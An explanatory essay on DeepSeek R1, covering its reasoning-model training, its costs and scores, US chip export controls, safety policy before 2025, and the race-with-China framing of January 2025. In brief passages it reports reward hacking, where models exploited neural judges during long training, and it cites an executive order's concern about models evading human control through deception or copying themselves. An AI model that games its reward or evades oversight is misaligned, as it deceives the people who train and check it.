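# DeepSeek R1, reasoning models and the framing of AI as a race

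## Capability shocks, race framing and safety resources before 2025

DeepSeek R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means DeepSeek trained it to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. R1 did about as well on mathematics and programming tests as o1, the best reasoning model that the American company OpenAI then offered the public. DeepSeek also published R1's trained parameters, so anyone could download and run it. A week later American technology shares fell sharply, and politicians and executives in the United States discussed the release mainly as news about competition with China.

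A common reading is that R1 made Americans worry more about Chinese competition and about chips, but did little for AI safety work. Either claim could be true without the other, and testing them requires a few definitions.

A capability shock is an AI release or result that changes, within days or weeks, what many people believe AI can do or who can do it. R1 is an example mostly because it changed beliefs about who can do it. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2025), a Washington think tank, R1's performance was far beyond what people in finance had expected of DeepSeek.

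A focusing event is a sudden, widely noticed event that pushes an issue onto the political agenda. The usual American example is the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. Congress created the space agency NASA the following July. Capability shocks and focusing events often coincide, but a good model does not always get attention. In May 2024, DeepSeek released a model that CSIS rates as best in its class among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download. The company's rise still surprised many American policymakers months later, according to *The H20 Problem*, a paper arguing for tighter chip controls from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank.

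Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between countries or companies in which coming second is the main danger. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* with the message "America Must Win the AI War". *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the online AI policy publication Transformer, opens with that advertisement and traces the narrative behind it to 2017.

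Safety resources are the money, staff, computing power, testing time and official authority that people devote to preventing harm from AI systems. Authority is easy to overlook because it costs little. The US government gained this kind of resource in October 2023, when President Joe Biden told his Commerce Secretary to collect the results of companies' safety tests.

### What would count as a response

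Increases in safety budgets, safety staff, testing duties or testing time would show that a shock had helped safety. Budgets are the plainest of these measures. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) reports that in 2023 a group of Chinese and Western researchers, meeting as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development money on safety, and on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. Staff means people in company safety teams and in safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Testing duties are legal obligations to examine a model or to report what an examination found. Testing time is the number of days or weeks that testers get with a model before its release. Outsiders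 rarely see this figure, and a company in a hurry can cut it without telling anyone. Speeches and declarations about safety count only if at least one of the four measures changes with them.

A racing response would show up as faster releases, more capital spending, looser rules and more talk of rivalry. Talk is the weakest evidence because people can talk about rivalry without committing to anything. Capital spending is much stronger evidence. According to IFP, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon spent $230 billion on AI infrastructure in 2024 and planned to spend $320 billion in 2025.

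These are separate measures, and both can rise together. A company may hire more testers and shorten its release schedule in the same quarter. Export controls, the American rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, fit neither list well. Denying chips to a rival moves no money or staff to safety work and does not by itself speed up domestic companies. The controls are evidence of concern about competition, which is the first half of the claim about R1. Some supporters argue that a longer lead gives the leading country time to be careful, but the controls become a safety response only if its companies spend that time on testing.

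### Sequence and cause

Some of what followed R1 would have happened without it. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day R1 was released. Presidents' staffs prepare first-day orders well in advance, so R1 is very unlikely to have prompted the decision. Transformer reported that David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, later cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right to revoke the order, a remark that on its own could give the impression that R1 was the cause.

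Existing trends also make R1's effect on spending hard to measure. The four companies planned to raise their spending by about 39 per cent from 2024 to 2025, but they were already building data centres on a huge scale before most of their investors had heard of DeepSeek. R1's effect is the difference between what they spent and what they would have spent without it, and nobody can observe the second figure.

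Researchers can better estimate an event's effect by comparing the affected group with one that the event should have affected less. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for American policy events, such as new export controls, in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They counted "forks", the copies of a public code repository that developers make so they can work on the code themselves. Around these events, average weekly forks per language-model repository rose by 0.143 for repositories associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. If the American figure represents what would have happened anyway, the rise specific to China was 0.131. Jin and colleagues rightly call this only an association, since something else could have influenced Chinese developers in the same weeks.

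Because R1 reached everyone at once, there is no unaffected group to compare against. Judging its effect therefore depends on weaker evidence about whether a decision was already in preparation, whether the trend changed after January 2025, and whether the decision-makers cited R1 before they acted or only afterwards. A flat safety budget after R1 doesn't prove that the release had no effect, because it may have prevented a cut or stopped a planned increase.

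### The response to ChatGPT and GPT-4

The last big capability shock before DeepSeek R1 came from OpenAI, which released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They also wanted new regulators, independent audits and "robust public funding for technical AI safety research".

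The letter eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures. When Fortune (2023) reported on it that March, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented, and no leading laboratory later announced a pause. The letter did not by itself change any budget or create any duty. Its signatories wrote of an "out-of-control race" between laboratories, but they saw the danger in the race itself rather than in losing it, which is the reverse of race framing. The letter's link to the capability shock is unusually clear because the signatories used GPT-4 to define where training should stop.

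Governments took longer and achieved more. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its central safety provision applied to "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security or public health, for instance by helping non-experts to make biological weapons or by evading human control through deception. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), the Commerce Secretary had 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing such models or meant to. The companies had to disclose:

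- their training activities and how they protected them from attack;
- who held the model's parameters and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done about them.

The reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. Biden gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, 270 days to help write guidelines for red-team testing. Until those guidelines were ready, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

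The provision required companies to report test results but gave officials no power to hold back a model that did badly. Its interim wording covered only tests that a company had chosen to conduct. The same document addressed both safety and foreign rivalry well before R1. In it, Biden also told the Commerce Secretary to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models with possible uses in cyberattacks.

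In the same week, the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China and 27 other signatories agreed in a declaration there that "particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI", including deliberate misuse and loss of control. The declaration included no budgets or binding duties. The summit's more durable result was the creation of safety institutes. Britain and the United States each announced one around the time of the summit, the American one inside NIST. In 2024 they and several other countries agreed to form a network of institutes to share information about models' capabilities and risks. China stayed outside the network and had not announced an institute of its own when Wasil and Durgin wrote that year.

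ChatGPT's role in the summit and the order is harder to judge than its role in the letter, because they came nearly a year after its release. Transformer's account supports some link. It reports that after ChatGPT, senior members of the Biden administration grew more worried about artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual work. But it also reports that this worry led them to conclude that the United States had to develop it before China.

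Congress held hearings but passed no general law on AI safety. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Most of the witnesses represented the AI industry. Leach, a critic of the industry, found that participants cast some alternative ways of governing AI as infeasible or even anti-American. Without such a law, the main American testing requirement rested on an executive order that lasted less than fifteen months. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the dates of its signing and repeal.

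### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes export rules, announced its first broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022, more than a month before ChatGPT came out. In the press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (BIS, 2022), officials gave mainly military reasons, saying that China used such chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. At a public briefing six days later, BIS linked the rules to a broader aim that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had set out in September, to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, according to a client note by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). Rivalry was therefore an official aim of chip policy before R1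 and the other shocks discussed here.

The chips are graphics processors made by the American company Nvidia. AI developers connect thousands of them in data centres to train models and for inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers. The H100 and its predecessor, the A100, were Nvidia's leading products for this work in 2022. The October rule barred both from China by requiring sellers to get a licence that BIS would normally refuse.

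One test in the 2022 rule was how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had a slower connection, 400 gigabytes per second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The A800 replaced the A100, and the H800 replaced the H100. A slower connection hinders training, where thousands of chips must keep passing results to one another, but it leaves each chip's computing power largely unchanged. By March 2023, Nvidia was marketing the H800 as an alternative that needed no export licence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence*.

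BIS closed this gap on 17 October 2023. It dropped connection speed as a test, kept the old limit on computing performance and added a limit on "performance density", roughly the computing performance per unit of chip area. A chip that exceeded either limit now needed a licence. The second limit was meant to prevent future workarounds, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). Nvidia (2023) told investors the same day that the rule covered the A100, A800, H100 and H800, and that it expected no meaningful loss in the near term because demand elsewhere was strong. The rule was due to take effect after 30 days, but regulators applied it to Nvidia's chips on 23 October, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*.

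The H800 had by then been on sale in China for about seven months. DeepSeek later used H800s to train R1, the model behind the shock of January 2025. American rules had allowed Nvidia to sell this type of chip to China for much of 2023.

Nvidia's next design for China was the H20, a cut-down H100 with fewer computing cores but fast memory. Having fewer cores makes it a poor chip for training. Inference, however, is often limited by memory speed, because a model has to fetch its parameters from memory again for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. IFP estimated that the H20 was about 20 per cent faster than the barred H100 for inference. The 2023 export limits were based on computing performance and ignored memory speed.

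| Nvidia chip | Difference from the standard product | Position in China up to the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 | None | BIS barred both in October 2022 |
| A800, H800 | Slower connection between chips | Legal under the 2022 rule; BIS barred both in October 2023 |
| H20 | Fewer computing cores, fast memory | Legal |

In December 2024 BIS extended its controls on sales to China to cover high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* lists this first among that month's changes. BIS also added 140 companies and organisations to its list of restricted buyers. The plan for the memory rule had leaked almost six months earlier, and according to IFP, the Chinese company Huawei used that time to stockpile a year's supply. The rule covered memory sold separately but not memory already packaged with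 a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20 in China.

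## How reasoning models work and what DeepSeek R1 cost

Up to 2023, AI companies improved language models mainly through larger pretraining runs, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. OpenAI made another method, reinforcement learning, public on 12 September 2024, when it released o1-preview, an early version of o1. In this method, the model writes many answers, a scoring rule grades them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. It works best in mathematics and programming because a computer can grade the answers by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running the code against tests.

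OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy kept rising as the company used more compute for reinforcement learning. Accuracy also rose when the finished model used more compute on each question, for instance by writing a longer chain of thought, the intermediate text before the final answer. OpenAI plotted compute on a logarithmic scale in both cases, so each further gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 solved 74.4 per cent of the problems with one attempt each, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary model at the time, solved 9.3 per cent.

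OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from users and showed them a summary, citing competitive advantage among other reasons. It also published too little about the training for anyone to repeat it, so outside researchers proposed rival theories of how o1 worked. DeepSeek published its method and displayed R1's reasoning in full. About a week after R1 came out, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the visible reasoning was probably one of the main reasons for the public's interest.

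### The base model, V3

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a language model it had released in December 2024. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a design that splits much of the model into many small networks and sends each token through only a few of them. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Since the computation needed to process a token depends on the parameters in use, V3 is far cheaper to train and run than a model of the same size that uses all its parameters for every token.

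The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes several other ways DeepSeek saved computing resources. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and computing time than the usual 16-bit ones. It compressed the data the model must keep about earlier tokens. It also scheduled the work so that chips could keep computing while they exchanged data, which helped because the H800's connection to other chips is slowed. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months, using 2,048 H800s.

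V3-Base is the version of V3 that came out of pretraining, and it was the starting point for R1. DeepSeek also gave V3-Base some further training to make the V3 chat model, using data that included reasoning examples generated by an early R1-series model. DeepSeek therefore had a working reasoning model before it released V3.

### GRPO, the training method

DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which it introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a small mathematics model. The standard method before it, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. This network is usually about as large as the model, so it needs a lot of memory. Its predictions are also poor for long chains of thought, in which the model may abandon its first approach halfway through.

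GRPO does without the second network. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and the software scores each answer against the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for answer *i*, *G* is the number of answers in the group, and *A<sub>i</sub>* is the "advantage", the score that training uses.

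Suppose the model writes four answers to a problem and a checker gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and the standard deviation is also 0.5 because every reward is 0.5 away from the mean. Each correct answer gets a score of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. Training then makes the tokens in the two correct answers more likely and the tokens in the two wrong ones less likely. Every token in an answer gets the same score, so nobody has to judge the individual steps.

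If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from a question that it always or never solves. Programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as in the formula in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). A correct answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rarer in its group. The only correct answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about 3.9, nearly four times what a correct answer gets in an evenly split group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cautions that this way of calculating advantages has trade-offs in its biases.

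Two further terms keep training stable. One limits how much a single update can gain by changing the probability of an answer. The other penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced this copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

GRPO's main benefit over PPO is that it needs less computing power. When DeepSeek compared the two on a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings but came close to GRPO after careful tuning.

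### R1-Zero

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to V3-Base, without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. The prompt told the model only to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The paper *DeepSeek-R1*, posted in January 2025 and published in revised form in *Nature* that September, describes a reward with two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for the right format. The problem set excluded mathematical proofs because a program cannot easily check them. DeepSeek also avoided using a neural network to judge reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes during long training, which researchers call reward hacking.

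DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew much longer, and words that signal checking, such as "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" hardly appeared early on, then spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek calls this change in reasoning an "aha moment" and presents it as a strategy the model developed by itself.

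R1-Zero had no worked examples in its reinforcement learning, but its base model, V3-Base, had already been trained on plenty of written reasoning. V3-Base's pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it collected those pages in ordinary web crawling and did not add them on purpose, though American accusations of deliberate copying followed. Part of R1-Zero's improvement also coincided with a change by DeepSeek's engineers, who doubled the maximum length of an answer at step 8,200. DeepSeek reports that both accuracy and answer length jumped at that point.

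### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to read. It mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, and it was poor at ordinary tasks such as writing. DeepSeek made R1 as a more usable model, again starting from V3-Base:

1. **First examples.** DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's correct and readable solutions, had people and V3 rewrite them in a conversational style, and trained V3-Base on several thousand of them.
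2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** It applied GRPO with automatic checking, and added a reward for staying in one language. This reward slightly lowered performance.
3. **A larger set of examples.** It had the resulting model answer many questions and kept about 600,000 correct solutions. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, then trained V3-Base on the combined set.
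4. **Reinforcement learning on everything.** It ran another 1,700 steps. In the last 400, neural networks also judged answers for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek kept this part short because longer training led to reward hacking.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports scores from successive stages of training, which show that R1-Zero already reasoned about as well as R1. Training on the first examples cut the AIME score from R1-Zero's 77.9 per cent to 59.0, and the later stages brought it back up to only 79.8. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent, below R1-Zero's 75.8. R1's large gains were in usability. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday requests, it scored 87.6 against R1-Zero's 24.7.

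DeepSeek also used its 800,000 examples to train six smaller models, built on the open-weight Qwen and Llama models from Alibaba and Meta. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9 per cent of the AIME problems, three times GPT-4o's share, but it did worse than GPT-4o on the science questions and had mixed results in programming. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 per cent of the AIME problems, while a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning solved only 47.0 per cent. A developer with a small model therefore gained more from copying R1's solutions than from repeating R1-Zero's training. R1's permissive licence allowed anyone to train other models on its outputs. By September 2025 users had downloaded the model 10.9 million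 times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

### R1's scores against o1

The table gives DeepSeek's own comparison of R1 with the December 2024 version of o1. The V3 column is for the chat model, and the difference between V3 and R1 shows how much the reasoning training added.

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
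|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics, % solved) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics, % solved) | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults, % fixed) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing, % correct) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, % correct) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
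| SimpleQA (short factual questions, % correct) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming and trailed it in science, code editing and factual knowledge. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble reaching OpenAI's service from mainland China, so the two companies may have run some tests differently. DeepSeek also acknowledges that old exam problems can leak into training data in reworded form, so it tested R1 on the 2025 AIME, which took place after the training. R1 solved 75 per cent of the problems and o1 solved 80 per cent, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain most of R1's score. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers.

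These results take a lot of computing at answer time. On 366 problems from mathematics contests held in 2024, R1 solved 61.8 per cent and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning for each. GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7 per cent. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score on the AIME only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent. A long chain of thought lets a model go back and correct an earlier mistake, which is not possible across independent attempts. Reasoning models thus shift part of the computing from training to inference, work for which Nvidia's H20 chip was still legal in China.

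### What the cost figures cover

The cost widely attributed to R1 in January 2025, about $5.6 million, was V3's. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* notes that R1's own cost was missing from the January paper and appeared only in the *Nature* version. DeepSeek used the same hourly rent for both models, so the two figures can be compared.

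| Work | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making the examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Total** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

The reasoning training added about 5 per cent to V3's chip-hours, and more than two thirds of that went on R1-Zero.

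The number of hours is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas to V3's size and training data and estimates that training took about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. The same calculation gives 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations. The reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order was about 34 times as high, so an American company could have trained a model like R1 and stayed far below it.

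The costs left out of the total are much larger than those it includes. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, methods and data. DeepSeek says it never had to restart the final V3 run from an earlier point, and a run that smooth usually follows many experiments. For R1, the company first tested its method on a 30-billion-parameter model using A100 chips, and it did not report what that work cost. Neither total includes salaries.

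The hourly rent is also hypothetical, because DeepSeek did not rent the servers, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions*. Amodei cites unconfirmed reports that the company had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and H20s, and puts their cost at around $1 billion. At the resulting average of about $20,000 a chip, the 2,048 chips used for V3 would have cost about $41 million to buy, seven times the advertised training cost.

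A rent-based figure is still useful for comparing training runs if the cost of each is calculated that way. Many comparisons in early 2025 compared DeepSeek's figure for one run with an American company's entire budget. Outside estimates of V3's real cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. The estimates vary so widely partly because people include different costs.

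### Whether V3 was on trend

Even in a fair comparison, V3 took about one-eleventh as much chip time to train as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out about five months earlier. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips, while V3 used 2.788 million and performed as well or better. But Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, eleven times as many as V3, so V3's mixture-of-experts design could account for nearly all of the difference. That design was already several years old, and Meta had chosen not to use it for Llama 3.1 405B, so the model is a poor guide to how cheaply other American companies could train.

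Amodei argued that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He had an interest in arguing this, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he wrote the essay to defend export controls, but he set out his reasoning in enough detail for others to check it. He compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he said had cost "a few $10M's" to train nine to twelve months earlier. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year, so an equally good model should by then have cost a third to a quarter as much. He also judged V3 to be weaker than Sonnet, by an amount equivalent to halving the training compute. Multiplying the fourfold fall by this factor of two, he concluded that V3 could have cost an eighth as much as Sonnet without beating the trend.

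Amodei's multiplication is right, but he used a generous time gap. DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024, so by his own account it came 7 to 10 months after Sonnet. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in that time. Doubling this for V3's weaker performance gives a factor of 4.5 to 6.3. The next table shows how much Sonnet must have cost for V3's $5.6 million to match the trend exactly. If Sonnet cost more than that, V3 was ahead of the trend.

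| Assumptions | Expected saving | Sonnet's cost if V3 was exactly on trend |
|---|---|---|
| Costs fall 4× a year, 12-month gap, V3 weaker by 2× | 8× | $45 million |
| Costs fall 4× a year, 7 to 10 months, V3 weaker by 2× | 4.5× to 6.3× | $25–35 million |
| Costs fall 4× a year, 7 to 10 months, V3 equally good | 2.2× to 3.2× | $13–18 million |
| Costs fall 1.68× a year, 7 to 10 months, V3 weaker by 2× | 2.7× to 3.1× | $15–17 million |

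The 1.68 in the last row is a 2020 estimate by Amodei's team. It covers only better algorithms, and he believes progress has sped up a lot since. If "a few" tens of millions means $20 million to $50 million, his conclusion holds comfortably across most of that range on his own assumptions. With the corrected time gap it could either hold or fail, and if V3 was as good as Sonnet, it fails.

Most of the argument therefore rests on the claim that V3 was weaker, for which Amodei gave little evidence. DeepSeek's figures in *DeepSeek-R1* are mixed. V3 beat the October 2024 version of Sonnet on the AIME by 39.2 per cent to 16.0 and had a much higher Codeforces rating. Sonnet was ahead in science and at fixing real software, the kind of work he stressed. *Anthropic CEO*, a critical post on Hugging Face, objects that he praised the coding of this newer Sonnet but gave the age of the original. If he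 did mix the two, the objection is fair, because the newer version came out closer to V3. But V3's strength in mathematics came partly from examples written by an R1-series model, so it is weaker evidence for cheap pretraining than it seems.

V3 was probably on the trend or somewhat ahead of it. These figures don't support the popular claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what had cost American companies billions.

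Amodei thought R1 much less interesting than V3. He argued that reasoning training was so new that raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and any company with a strong base model could afford that. He called this a temporary "crossover point", which would pass once the leading companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on reinforcement learning. The $294,000 figure DeepSeek later gave falls within his range. R1's low cost was therefore weak evidence of how DeepSeek would fare when this stage became expensive.

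The best reply concerns R1-Zero, which Amodei's essay never mentions. A commenter in the online discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* quoted the team behind ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning test, as saying that "R1-Zero is significantly more important than R1", and asked whether the big laboratories already knew what it had demonstrated. OpenAI may well have known. Other developers now had a published method, which required a strong base model, problems with checkable answers and a few hundred thousand dollars of computing, but no large collection of human-written solutions. The shock changed beliefs about who could build such a model, so the method's publication may matter more than whether DeepSeek found it first. However, a strong base model is expensive. DeepSeek's weaker result with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model suggests that the method works far better on a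 base as strong as V3, which few organisations could train.

### The gap in late 2026

By late 2026 the best closed models were clearly ahead of the best open-weight ones. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines many tests into an Intelligence Index, and in September 2026 its page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* showed that closed Anthropic model with the top score, 58. According to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026), the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of two other Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44. VentureBeat's *'Better than DeepSeek'*, also from September, reported a score of 39 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

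On those figures, the open-weight leader was about 12 points behind and DeepSeek's model was 19 behind. "Flash" usually means a smaller and cheaper model, so the 19-point gap may overstate how far the company had fallen behind. Index points do not convert neatly into months, and the index measures different things from the Chatbot Arena votes that put R1 level with o1 in January 2025. Still, the lead fits Amodei's prediction that parity in reasoning models would be brief. His essay gave less reason to expect that several Chinese companies would be competing for the open-weight lead, with DeepSeek's model behind them.

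## January 2025: why R1 was read as a race with China

DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January 2025, a public holiday in the United States and the day of Donald Trump's inauguration. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day. On Tuesday he appeared at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank to announce Stargate, a new company that would build AI data centres in the United States. According to *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (The American Presidency Project, 2025), SoftBank's Masayoshi Son promised to start with $100 billion and reach $500 billion within four years. Trump offered emergency declarations so that the companies could build power plants quickly. He also cited foreign competition as a reason to do the work in the United States: "China is a competitor,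 and others are competitors." Larry Ellison of Oracle said the first data centres were already under construction in Texas, so Stargate was not a response to R1.

On 23 January Trump signed an order on AI. Its aim, as quoted by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". R Street cites both the order and politicians' remarks about DeepSeek as signs that Washington was taking technological rivalry more seriously. The dates don't support that reading of the order, because Trump signed it four days before the markets fell and party leaders began to talk about DeepSeek. Within three days of R1's release, the new administration had ended the duty to report safety tests, backed a huge building programme and made dominance its stated goal, all of which it probably would have done without R1.

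### Why the reaction came a week late

R1 was already public when American stock markets traded from 21 to 24 January, but there was no sell-off comparable to the one on Monday 27 January. Over the weekend in between, DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, according to International Business Times' *Trump Says DeepSeek AI Should Be 'Wake Up Call'*. On the Monday, Nvidia's share price fell by 17 per cent. R Street puts Nvidia's loss in market value at $589 billion, more than half of the roughly $1 trillion that American shares lost.

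*What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, Huw Roberts's commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, gives two reasons for the panic. R1 suggested that companies could build competitive models with less computing power than investors had assumed, and that American AI companies would face stronger Chinese competitors. The fall in Nvidia's share price fits the first reason better, because Nvidia sells chips to whichever American company is ahead. Investors were therefore worried at least partly about a possible glut of chips, rather than about China overtaking the United States.

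Yasir Atalan, in CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, thought even that fear was misplaced because he expected cheaper training to draw in more developers and raise total demand for chips. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which people often use more of a resource once they can use it more efficiently.

Little about the technology changed between 20 and 27 January. DeepSeek had published V3 and its training cost in December, and it released R1's test scores with the model. The reaction was most likely delayed because the news took time to spread beyond specialists. Few people outside the field read technical reports, but anyone could try DeepSeek's free app, which displayed R1's reasoning as it worked. Journalists and investors could also understand that the app was at the top of the download chart without knowing what a reasoning model was. In the first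 few days, DeepSeek competed for attention with an inauguration, a stream of presidential orders and Stargate.

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, seems to have encountered the news in this way. On 27 January, a week after R1's release, he spoke of "today's announcement from China", according to the Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In a longer speech the next day, he said that the app had reached the top of Apple's chart "within hours" of DeepSeek's announcement, though it had taken about five days. For Schumer, the event began with the app and the market crash, so he saw R1 as a story about a Chinese company overtaking American ones. That story had little to do with the features that mattered most to researchers, such as the published training method.

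### What American politicians took from R1

The Sputnik comparison spread from a post on X on Sunday 26 January by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen did not call for any policy in it, but his views were well known. In an earlier essay against AI safety regulation, which Transformer quotes, he had written that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

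Trump addressed House Republicans at his golf resort near Miami on the Monday evening. The Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025) lists AI among many subjects, including border security and the governor of Colorado. Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call for our industries", and several outlets put the phrase in their headlines.

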